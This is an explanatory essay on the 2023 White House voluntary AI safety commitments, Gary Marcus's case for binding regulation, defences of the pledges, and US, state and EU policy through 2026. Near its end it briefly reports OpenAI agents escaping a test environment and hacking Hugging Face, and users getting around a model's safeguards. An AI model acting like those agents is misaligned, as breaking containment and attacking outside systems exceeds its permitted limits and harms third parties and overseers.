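# Gary Marcus's objection to the July 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments

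## What did the seven companies promise the White House?

On 21 July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House on the safety, security and trustworthiness of their systems. The Biden administration presented these as an interim step towards binding regulation, meaning rules that a public authority or court can punish companies for breaking. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that promises without enforcement or transparency could not replace such regulation.

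The seven companies were Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all established technology giants, and Anthropic, Inflection and OpenAI, younger firms that existed to build AI. All seven worked on generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, which was attracting heavy investment. In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris had called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each of the seven sent a president or chief executive to the July meeting (in Amazon's case, the head of its cloud business), according to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge*.

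The White House published two documents that day. One was a fact sheet, which lists the companies and summarizes each promise in a few sentences. A copy is kept in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The other document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains the commitments themselves but refers only to "several companies" without naming them. OpenAI, one of the signatories, republished this longer text on its own site in *Moving AI governance forward*. In places the fact sheet describes the promises more generously than the longer text does, so anyone who wants to know what a company actually took on has to read the longer one.

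### The eight commitments

The list begins with red-teaming, which means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The July text has no definition of the word. Biden's executive order on AI that October, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has one: a structured effort to find flaws, most often the job of a dedicated team that adopts an adversary's methods. Each company promised to develop a red-teaming regime, with help from independent experts, for every major public release of a model "within scope", which in July 2023 meant a model stronger than anything then on the market. The testers are to give "significant attention" to five areas:

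- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as help with building a weapon
- hacking ability
- what a system can do once it has tools or controls physical equipment
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias

This is one of the more detailed promises, but it leaves a great deal up to the company because it sets no minimum amount of testing and names no tester. Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller noted this gap the day it was announced, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*. Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) gave the example of a hacking convention in Las Vegas the following month, where some of the companies would submit their systems for outside testing.

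The commitments also don't tie test results to release decisions. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, point out that the text doesn't specify whether senior managers must see the results before they approve a launch, or whether outsiders get to test the final version of a model rather than an earlier one. A company could red-team a model, find it dangerous and release it anyway without breaking the first commitment. The White House wrote in the preamble that companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before release, but the preamble is not part of the list the companies agreed to.

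The commitment on information sharing is weaker, since the companies promise only to "work toward" it. They do firmly promise to establish or join a forum that develops shared safety standards. Such a forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and the companies will engage with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate". A company could therefore join a forum, tell it very little, and still keep the part of the commitment that anyone could check. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

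The third commitment concerns model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The requirements are fairly concrete. A company must limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". However, the insider programme has to match the protection the company already gives its most valuable trade secrets, so the company's own practice sets the standard.

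The weight-security promise also covers only weights that a company has not released. Meta had put the weights of its LLaMA 2 model online that same month for nearly anyone to download, and the commitments did not prevent it from doing so again. The fact sheet says that weights should be released only when the company intends to release them and has considered the security risks. Neither document explains how a company should weigh those risks.

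The companies also promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who responsibly disclose weaknesses in systems within scope, or to add their AI systems to their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay people for finding security holes. A company that already had such a programme could easily keep this promise. According to the fact sheet, a reporting mechanism lets companies find problems and fix them quickly. The commitment does not require companies to fix reported flaws, and it does not protect the people who report them from legal action.

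The fifth commitment covers provenance and watermarking. Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and what has happened to it since. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US government's standards institute, distinguishes two ways of keeping that record. A watermark is embedded in the content, for example in the pixels of an image, and is typically hard to remove, while metadata is information attached to the content. The companies promised robust mechanisms of one or both kinds for sound and images that their systems create, plus tools for checking whether a given piece came from their own system. The watermark or metadata should identify the service or model but need not identify the user.

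The watermarking commitment has wide exceptions. Companies don't have to mark content that people can readily tell from reality, or things like the default voice of an AI assistant. The commitment applies only to in-scope systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking, and it sets no deadline for developing it. It also covers only audio and visual material, not text, as Ee and O'Brien noticed. In the fact sheet, however, the companies commit to letting users know when "content" is AI-generated, and Axios accordingly listed text among the things they would mark.

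Under the sixth commitment, a company must publish a report for each significant new model in scope. The report should include the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. In the red-teaming commitment, the companies also promised to disclose their testing procedures in these reports. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), who later scored the companies against the commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, observe that public reporting is the only commitment under which the companies agreed to make such information public.

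Even here, companies publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company judges that for itself. Some such exception is surely sensible, since a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen would itself be dangerous. But the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows that Biden left the exception out at the ceremony, describing the obligation simply as making the results of risk assessments public.

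Wang and colleagues single out the seventh commitment as the clearest case of vagueness in the document. Its heading is about prioritizing research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and privacy. In the text below it, the companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing safety research and privacy, protecting children, and managing AI's risks so that people can enjoy its benefits. Stopping a model from generating child abuse imagery and monitoring how young children use a chatbot both protect children, but they are very different tasks, and the text doesn't specify which one a company has committed to.

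The last commitment, which places no restraint on the companies, is to support the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, that can help with challenges such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. The companies also agree to support the training of students and workers and to help citizens understand the technology. The text specifies no amount of money and no projects. A company whose business is building frontier models would find most of this commitment hard to break.

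### Which models the promises covered

Under a scope clause near the top of the July text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The clause therefore excluded every model that the public could use on the day of the announcement.

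The scope limit does not apply to all eight commitments. The phrase "in scope" or "within scope" appears in the commitments on red-teaming, weight security, third-party reporting, provenance and public reporting, but not in those on information sharing, societal risks and society's greatest challenges. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* therefore slightly overstated the limit when it described the pledges as pertaining only to forthcoming frontier models. Still, the promises with the most definite wording applied only to models that nobody had yet released, while the ones that applied from the first day were, apart from the duty to join a forum, the vaguest on the list.

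The text has no test for "overall more powerful" either. A new model might beat GPT-4 at programming and lose to it at chemistry. The word "current" is also ambiguous. The named examples suggest a threshold fixed in July 2023, so any later model stronger than GPT-4 and its rivals would be covered. If the threshold instead rises as newer models come out, a company that releases the second-best model in the world would not have to red-team it. The fixed reading seems more natural.

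On 12 September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House named them in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) and set out their promises in a revised text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). The revised scope clause covers any model more powerful overall than the signatory's own most powerful model so far, and drops the comparison with the industry.

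The July and September clauses are nearly equivalent for a company already at the frontier, but the September clause is much stricter for a company some way behind. Under the July wording, such a company could have kept improving its models for a long time without passing GPT-4, and so without having to do any red-teaming or publish any reports. The September clause fits less well for signatories that largely do not develop models. Wang and colleagues cite weight security as a promise that seems inappropriate for such companies.

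Other edits in September loosened the text. A new sentence in the introduction says that companies have different responsibilities depending on their roles in developing AI. Red-teaming and information sharing must now be consistent with privacy law, regulations and contractual obligations, and the five areas of testing apply "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The September announcement covered only the eight new companies, so the first seven apparently stayed under the July wording.

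Apple became the sixteenth company to sign in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence. The White House announced this in one sentence of *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), without indicating which version of the commitments Apple had accepted. The difference could matter a good deal for Apple, depending on how its models compared with GPT-4.

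### What the document lacks

Biden said in July that the companies would implement the commitments immediately, but the text sets no deadlines or measures of success. When Axios reported the announcement, the White House could not give a timeline for companies to report on their progress or for outsiders to check it. The reports under the sixth commitment are about models. No company has to tell the government or the public whether it has kept the other seven promises, and no official or independent body is responsible for checking.

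The document also sets no penalties and gives the government no means of enforcing it. Jeff Zients, then White House chief of staff, said in an interview that the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce the commitments, but immediately added that legislation was necessary. A company needs nobody's approval before it releases a model, and according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards*, the firms have to report risks such as bias or inappropriate use but do not have to eliminate them. The Center for AI Safety similarly pointed out that the companies promised to assess dangers without promising any particular response, and that they set no "red line" of capability beyond which they would hold a model back.

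The companies also did not agree to disclose what data they train their models on, which likely includes large amounts of copyrighted work. They did not agree to pay the people who made that work either.

### When the promises end

The companies "intend" to keep the commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" are in force. The September text has the same sentence. It is hard to hold a company to an intention, because a company that dropped out could say its intentions had changed. It is also unclear what would end the promises, since the clause does not specify a country or a level of government. The European Union's AI Act is binding law on some of the same subjects, but it is unclear whether a European law can release an American company from a promise it made in Washington. It is also unclear whether a law on red-teaming alone would end one commitment or all eight.

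US federal action has not obviously met the condition. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, but Wang and colleagues note that the companies' commitments survived. In June 2026 the White House issued a new order that lets the government test AI models within 30 days of their public release. Both The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* and CIO Dive describe that review as voluntary. A voluntary review is hard to count as regulation on the same issues, so as far as federal rules go, the 2023 promises should still be in effect in December 2026.

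## What did Marcus object to, and what did he want instead?

Gary Marcus is an author, an entrepreneur and an emeritus professor at New York University. On 16 May 2023 he testified at a US Senate hearing on AI alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman and IBM's Christina Montgomery, as he recalls in Aventine's podcast *The Race to Control AI*.

Marcus apparently wrote no newsletter post about the commitments when the companies made them. His index of that year's posts, *Sitemap* (2023), lists nothing between a June essay on AI oversight and a piece about whether generative AI might turn out to be a dud, although it would not show a post he had since deleted. The best evidence of his objection is therefore what he wrote before and after July 2023. The June texts are about self-regulation in general, since the eight commitments did not yet exist.

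### The fear of regulatory capture

Marcus published "Two Models of AI Oversight" on 12 June 2023 in his newsletter, then called The Road to AI We Can Trust and now called Marcus on AI. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, reprinted it as *Controlling AI* (2023). He was pleased with the Senate, where the parties agreed more than he had expected. Altman had even backed his proposal for an international AI agency.

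Marcus worried about regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them in their own favour. He feared that governments would entrench the biggest companies and do too little for everyone else. Scientists were barely mentioned when Harris met the technology executives in May, and Marcus thought such events sent the wrong message unless independent scientists, ethicists and civil society groups also took part. "We don't need more photo opportunities, we need regulation—with teeth," he wrote. The White House announced the commitments less than six weeks later.

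Marcus used Microsoft as an example of a company whose products did not match its public statements. Microsoft was telling the public that transparency and safety were key, but its Bing search engine ran on GPT-4, and scientists outside the companies did not know how GPT-4 worked or what data OpenAI had trained it on. Marcus considered the training data vital because it can bias a system in ways that affect people's political views or an employer's hiring decisions. On safety, Bing had defamed people and reversed the meaning of articles it was supposed to report. He wanted the government to tell such companies that transparency and safety were requirements, and that it would not let them keep flouting those requirements.

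Marcus had sat three feet from Altman at the hearing and thought he was at least partly sincere in asking for regulation, but didn't think this mattered much. Microsoft was rumoured to have access to all of OpenAI's models, so its chief executive, Satya Nadella, could race ahead whatever Altman wanted. Marcus argued that society would never let drug companies regulate themselves entirely, and that it shouldn't let AI companies do so either. If he is right, his objection to the July commitments holds even if the executives who made them at the White House meant what they promised.

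### What he wanted the government to do

The essay contains five minimum demands: approval before large-scale release, independent audits afterwards, consent for the use of copyrighted work, labels on machine-made content, and liability for harm. Marcus filled in many of the details the next day in *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), his written answers to senators' questions.

Approval was the most ambitious of these. A company that wanted to deploy an AI system widely would first have to show that the benefits outweighed the risks, much as a drug company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a medicine. The company would submit a safety case, meaning an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough to release. Outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data or safeguards. Small research deployments would need little more than registration.

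The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug trial typically tests one product against one condition, whereas people use a chatbot for thousands of purposes. It is hard to see how an examiner would add up the benefits and risks of all of them. In neither text did Marcus explain how to do this, or how big a deployment had to be before it needed approval. He told the senators that he was no expert in the exact structure of regulatory agencies, and offered the FDA's organization chart as a starting point for discussion.

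After release, independent auditors would keep checking systems for problems such as bias and medical misinformation, and the government would compel companies to cooperate. Companies could train on copyrighted work only if its owners had opted in. Government inspectors could ask whether a particular artwork was in a system's training data, and the companies would pay for the inspections. After a grace period of perhaps three years, any system that could not trace its sources and pay their creators would lose legal access to all copyrighted material.

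Marcus wanted the government to require licences and watermarks for generative systems so that people could trace a harm back to the system that caused it. Companies would be liable even for indirect harms, such as when criminals used their tools to run armies of bots. He also wanted a national AI agency to watch for new risks and act on them quickly, though he admitted that the fundamental difficulty was that AI moved much faster than government.

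Some of this resembles the July promises on watermarking and red-teaming. The main difference is that under Marcus's scheme, an outside examiner could decide that a company hadn't tested enough and demand more evidence before a launch.

### Three claims within the objection

Marcus argues against self-regulation by claiming that companies face no penalty for breaking promises, that outsiders cannot detect broken promises, and that promises can delay or distort the law. Each claim needs different evidence. In July 2023, other critics applied these claims directly to the commitments.

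The complaint about penalties came from both the right and the left. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the pledge "toothless" in a report by the Daily Caller News Foundation and expected everything to carry on essentially as normal. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, asked Congress and regulators for enforceable rules, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Companies might still face a penalty for breaking the pledge. The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could enforce the promises. But the commission would first have to find out that a company had broken one.

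Marcus's GPT-4 example shows why that could be difficult, since nobody can check a company's claims about its training data without seeing the data. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, raised a related problem in *Now Let's See Action*, a letter he published the week after the announcement. He thought most of the commitments were so vague that the companies and the White House could declare success without doing much that was new. He made an exception for watermarking, which he considered concrete enough to test the voluntary approach. Vagueness is arguably worse than secrecy here, because even full disclosure won't show whether a company has broken a promise whose meaning is unclear.

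Voluntary promises might delay legislation, if lawmakers come to think the problem is under control, or shape it, if lawmakers copy what the companies have already accepted. Marcus's June essay is mostly about companies shaping the rules. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy lab at the University of California, Berkeley, had the same concern about the commitments. She told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded", and contrasted America's voluntary measures with the law the European Union was about to pass.

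This claim is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done if the companies had promised nothing. Some later evidence suggests that even voluntary rules are fragile. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that in May 2026 President Trump was about to sign an AI order that disclaimed any mandatory authority, and a few last-minute phone calls were enough to stop it. But that episode involved private lobbying, and it doesn't show that an earlier promise delayed a law.

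This claim matters because promises that merely lack penalties and checks may be nearly worthless, but a government loses little by collecting them. They are harmful only if they get in the way of something better. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, evidently thought they need not do so. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), he called the commitments "a valuable first step" that must lead to binding regulation. Scharre and Marcus both wanted binding rules, and one can agree with Marcus that promises are no substitute for them and still welcome the promises.

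### Why a penalty needs transparency

The problems of punishment and detection make each other worse, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a company cares only about money. It will keep a promise when

cost of compliance < chance of detection × penalty

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Keeping the promise means extra safety testing, which costs the company $10 million.

| Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
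|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million | $50 million | Keep the promise |
| 5% | $100 million | $5 million | Break it |
| 0% | $10 billion | $0 | Break it |
| 100% | $0 | $0 | Break it |

With a penalty of $100 million, the company keeps its promise only if the chance of getting caught is above 10%. If outsiders can't check whether it did the testing, that chance is zero, and even a $10 billion fine wouldn't deter it. Perfect transparency doesn't help either if a company that gets caught faces no penalty. This is a reason for Marcus to ask for both liability and independent audits, since neither would do much alone.

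The calculation leaves out reputation. A company that breaks a public promise may lose customers or staff even if no regulator acts, so the penalty in the last row is probably above zero. But a company's reputation suffers only if people find out, so this penalty doesn't deter a company when outsiders can't see its testing.

The argument also leaves out companies that want the safeguards anyway. A company that has spent heavily on training a model has good reason to protect the weights from theft, and some executives and engineers care about safety for its own sake. In these cases the company would comply without penalties or audits. The argument is therefore strongest for promises that are expensive or delay a launch, and that mainly protect people outside the company. Thorough red-teaming for societal harms is a plausible example.

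### From Biden's order to Trump's accord

On 30 October 2023 the White House released a fact sheet on Biden's executive order on AI. Marcus responded in *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI*, before he had seen the order itself. He liked a lot about the order, especially its breadth, and called it a high initial bar. But he thought its effect would depend on the exact wording, enforcement, and how much of it was binding.

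Marcus concentrated on a requirement for companies to notify the government when they trained a model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and to share their red-teaming results. He asked who would decide what counted as a serious risk, and whether the public would ever see the results. He expected companies to argue that their own products fell below the threshold. Missy Cummings, an engineer who read his post, pointed out that the requirement covered only foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. A company could therefore avoid the requirement by adding other components to its system and saying that it was something else.

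Marcus read the fact sheet as letting a company release a product with clear risks as long as it told the government about them. He wanted independent scientists to review AI systems in a process similar to the FDA's, which requires evidence that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. He would therefore have objected even if the July commitments had been law and every company had obeyed them, because companies would still have decided what to release.

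Marcus continued his argument about liability in his book *Taming Silicon Valley*. The introduction to *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), quotes his complaint that AI companies want the public to absorb the damage from their products, such as kidnapping schemes that use cloned voices, while the companies pay for none of it.

Trump's June 2026 order on testing models before release delighted Marcus at first. In *When dreams for AI sanity come true*, he recalled that such checks were the first of three suggestions he gave Senator John Kennedy at the 2023 hearing. Less than two weeks later, in *The White House’s shambolic AI policy*, he still considered the order a step in the right direction but called the testing too weak. He objected that it was voluntary, so companies could ignore it, and that it dealt mainly with cybersecurity and covered almost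 none of the harms Florida had alleged in a lawsuit against OpenAI. He noted that states could still sue, but only after the harm had happened.

In the same post, Marcus also criticized a binding measure. The Commerce Department had just issued an export control order that effectively shut down Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, at least for a time, after Amazon showed officials that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Marcus thought the order was hasty and arbitrary, since people can get around the safeguards of essentially every language model. So he does not support a measure simply because it is binding. He wanted the government to examine models for the full range of known risks before their mass release, calmly and with bipartisan support.

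By the end of August, Marcus had also proposed that companies should have to follow industry best practices, as financial firms do, and should face liability, including criminal liability, if they neglected them and caused harm. The required practices would change over time, which partly addresses his 2023 worry that governments move too slowly to keep up with the technology. He made the proposal in an interview by Brangham and Norris for PBS, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that act with little supervision, had got out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI platform. He blamed OpenAI's weak monitoring for the incident.

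That August, the White House and the leading AI companies agreed on a framework for government reviews of new models, but the administration did not plan to publish the framework, Fortune (2026) reported. In that respect, the voluntary approach had become less transparent than it was in July 2023, when outsiders could read the commitments.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed another voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Each company would work with an independent external auditor, and a committee of its own board would evaluate the auditor's reports. Marcus had asked for independent audits in 2023, but he wanted the government to mandate them. He responded to the accord the same day, saying that self-regulation was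 not enough (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). A week later he told Fox Business that AI would cost lives and that the White House's safety frameworks were insufficient (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026).

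## What is the case for voluntary commitments?

Many who defended the commitments in July 2023 also wanted binding regulation. They disagreed with Marcus mainly about how useful promises would be until regulation was in place.

### A stopgap while Congress deliberated

Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, thought AI was moving too fast to wait for a law. He said in Fox Business' *Can AI companies be trusted to self-regulate under White House rules?* that the pledges would put safeguards in place while Congress worked out a legal framework, but were "not a permanent solution". The White House likewise promised, in the fact sheet that AGORA preserves, to follow the commitments with an executive order and bipartisan legislation.

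Pledges could also cover much of the industry quickly because it was so concentrated. Tim Fist, a fellow at CNAS, pointed out that the seven companies included most of those with the expertise and computing power to build frontier systems. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, told Tech Brew that the agreement had "no teeth", but she could imagine that the White House had turned to pledges because a split Congress left it few other options.

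However, the most definite promises applied only to future models, and none had a deadline. As Morar and Trivedi (2023), of the think tank New America, argued in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, companies in a fierce race have little reason to put transparency first without target dates. They welcomed the pledges but warned that American legislation might take a long time. They were right, and a weak stopgap is harder to defend after three years. Still, Bender wanted the government to regulate instead of compromising with companies, and it is hard to see what the White House could have got through Congress that summer.

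### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce the promises?

The promises may not be entirely voluntary once a company has made them. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against companies that deceive consumers. Kelley Drye, the law firm that raised this possibility in July 2023, pointed out that the FTC had often used this power against companies that broke voluntary promises. Many had falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield rules for moving Europeans' data to the United States, and others had falsely claimed to follow the advertising industry's own principles.

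The FTC's test for deception has three parts, which Arnold & Porter (2026), another law firm, summarize. There must be a representation, omission or practice, it must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and it must do so in a material way, meaning roughly that it could affect what the consumer decides. Suppose that a signatory releases a powerful new model without testing whether it can help hackers:

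- **Representation.** The company's leaders affirmed the commitments at the White House, and some companies repeated them on their own websites.
- **Misleading a reasonable consumer.** The FTC looks at the overall impression a statement leaves, so careful hedging protects a company less than it would in a contract.
- **Materiality.** A business choosing an AI system may well care whether anyone tested it for security risks. It is much harder to argue that a customer chose a chatbot because its maker had promised to support work on climate change.

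This route would therefore work best for promises about testing and public reporting, which Kelley Drye also considered the most enforceable. State authorities have nearly the same powers as the FTC, so they could also bring a case.

Furchtgott-Roth and Arner, two researchers at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation* that the FTC could not sensibly enforce an agreement to which it was not a party, on a subject Congress had given it no authority to regulate. They also objected that the threat of enforcement had come from an anonymous FTC official quoted in the Washington Post. The first objection seems weak, because the FTC would be punishing a false statement to consumers, not enforcing a contract. Their complaint that the commitments were vague is stronger, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise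 only to "work toward" something.

The FTC does not appear to have tried this route. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes recent AI cases, none of which concerns the commitments. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the FTC to avoid theories of liability that unduly burden innovation. That December, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that the previous commission had restricted because customers could use it to write fake reviews.

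But the FTC still pursues companies that lie about their products. It acted against Workado, for example, for overstating the accuracy of a tool that detects AI-written text. It could plausibly do the same to a company that falsely advertised its model as red-teamed, but probably not to one that quietly did less testing than people expected.

Enforcement through deception law also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. It punishes only companies that make promises, and a specific promise is riskier than a vague one. A statute on testing would avoid this problem because it would apply to companies whether or not they had promised anything.

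### Records and norms

Nonnecke (2023) gave the fullest defence of the commitments in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*. She argued that testing and reporting would generate extensive documentation, which the FTC could use as evidence. Auditors and researchers would get a better view of AI systems at a time when technology companies were laying off trust and safety staff and making outside research more expensive. Rivals would also share information about risks they had in common.

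She thought voluntary disclosure might even work better than a mandate, at least at first. A court had struck down a Maryland law that forced online platforms to publish data about political advertisements, ruling that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. A law forcing AI companies to open up their data and models could spend years in court for the same reason, but a company's voluntary disclosure can't be challenged on that ground.

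The case is weakest on how much the companies agreed to share. Nonnecke wrote that they would invest in tools giving auditors and researchers access to data and models. But the tools in the July text are for checking whether an image or recording came from a company's own system, which is much less useful to an auditor. Internal test records help the FTC only if it investigates. Fist, who also applauded the commitments, wanted companies to have a way to prove they had met them. He thought this mattered especially in security, where a company can nominally do what it promised without doing it well enough.

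Nonnecke was less enthusiastic about the commitments than her essay's title suggests. Six days before the essay appeared, Tech Brew quoted her doubts about the companies' motives and reported that neither she nor Bender expected much from the commitments, though the second point is the reporter's paraphrase and may be blunter than what she said. In the essay she called the commitments a game changer, but granted that they were easy to criticize as weak, vague and late, and that companies had financial reasons to write flattering reports. In both pieces she compared the commitments unfavourably with the European Union's coming law and put much of her hope in the FTC. She argued that in the United States, where party politics often blocks AI legislation, the commitments "may well be the strongest possible steps".

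Voluntary action might also work by changing what people expect of AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the original signatories, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for norms to spread, but the evidence is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and he names no company that changed. His account also concerns practices one company adopted by itself, not promises seven companies made together.

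### Trying methods before fixing the rules

In 2023 nobody knew how best to test a frontier model, so any particular tests required by law might have been the wrong ones. Caleb Withers, a research assistant at CNAS, wrote that there was no straightforward way to identify all of a system's dangerous capabilities, and for that reason he welcomed the commitments' emphasis on outside testing and shared methods.

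Three years later, Amodei made a similar argument about that period in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic already thought that AI might one day escape human control or help people build biological weapons, but it didn't know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Rules written too early might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

But uncertainty about the right tests is not a reason to make reporting optional. Amodei himself concluded that developers should have to disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, and in 2025 Anthropic supported laws requiring this. Such a law can let a company choose its own tests and still punish it for hiding the results. So the need for flexibility is a good argument against detailed early rules, but it does little to show that a voluntary commitment is better than a flexible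 law.

Some defenders liked flexibility for a different reason. Pete Erickson, who runs the technology events firm Modev, told Fox Business that the industry should pursue voluntary initiatives "to avoid draconian legislation". He compared the agreement to Hollywood's voluntary film ratings and expected any eventual law to enforce standards that the industry had set. This is close to what Marcus meant by regulatory capture. It is also hard to reconcile with Kovacevich's defence, since Kovacevich wanted promises to fill the time until Congress acted, while Erickson hoped they would prevent at least the stricter laws.

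Smaller firms also worried about industry standards. Arijit Sengupta, founder of the AI company Aible, said large companies could easily afford to promise "process-oriented activities" that would become expensive distractions for small ones.

### Did the promises lead to binding law?

The White House and Paul Scharre of CNAS both saw the commitments as a step towards binding regulation. Binding rules did follow, at the federal level for a time and then in several states and Europe, but it is much less clear that the commitments contributed to them.

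Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their red-teaming and their protection of model weights. This turned parts of two commitments into legal duties within about three months, which is the best evidence for Scharre's view. However, the administration was already working on an order when it announced the commitments, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) noted. The same White House wrote both documents, so their overlap isn't surprising. The promises may have made the duties easier to impose, since a company could hardly object to reporting tests it had agreed to run, but there is no direct evidence of this.

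The order lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it in January 2025 and, according to DiResta, told agencies to review what they had done under it and undo whatever conflicted with his new policy. Michael Depp of CNAS had warned in July 2023 that moving beyond nonbinding statements would take an act of Congress.

State laws have proved more durable. California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. Amodei describes all three as transparency laws. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, so a company there can no longer drop its public reporting just because it has changed its mind. But the laws leave much of the checking to the companies. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an Anthropic policy framework with the same title as Amodei's essay, presents regular review by independent evaluators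 as a step beyond what California and New York require.

Anthropic says it helped to pass these laws, so at least one signatory went on to support binding rules. But Amodei attributes that support to the need for better evidence about risks and doesn't mention the 2023 commitments. The laws also faced opposition in Washington, where the White House backed a provision against state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025, according to Tech Policy Press.

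The European Union's AI Act is the strongest of these laws, but the commitments cannot have prompted it, because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

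The EU AI Act may already affect what companies tell regulators. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office after the Hugging Face hack in July 2026. The institute adds that recent assessments suggest American state laws may be ill-equipped for such incidents. But OpenAI also told the public, so it might have informed the AI Office even without a legal duty.

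US federal policy is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that voluntary commitments lead to law. The review of new models under Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. The order also rules out interpreting the review framework as a mandatory licensing scheme.

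The White House declared its framework for testing AI models finished on 3 August but would not say who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The next day, officials went over a draft with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which had signed the 2023 commitments. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt lower-cost open models. The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains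 hidden*.

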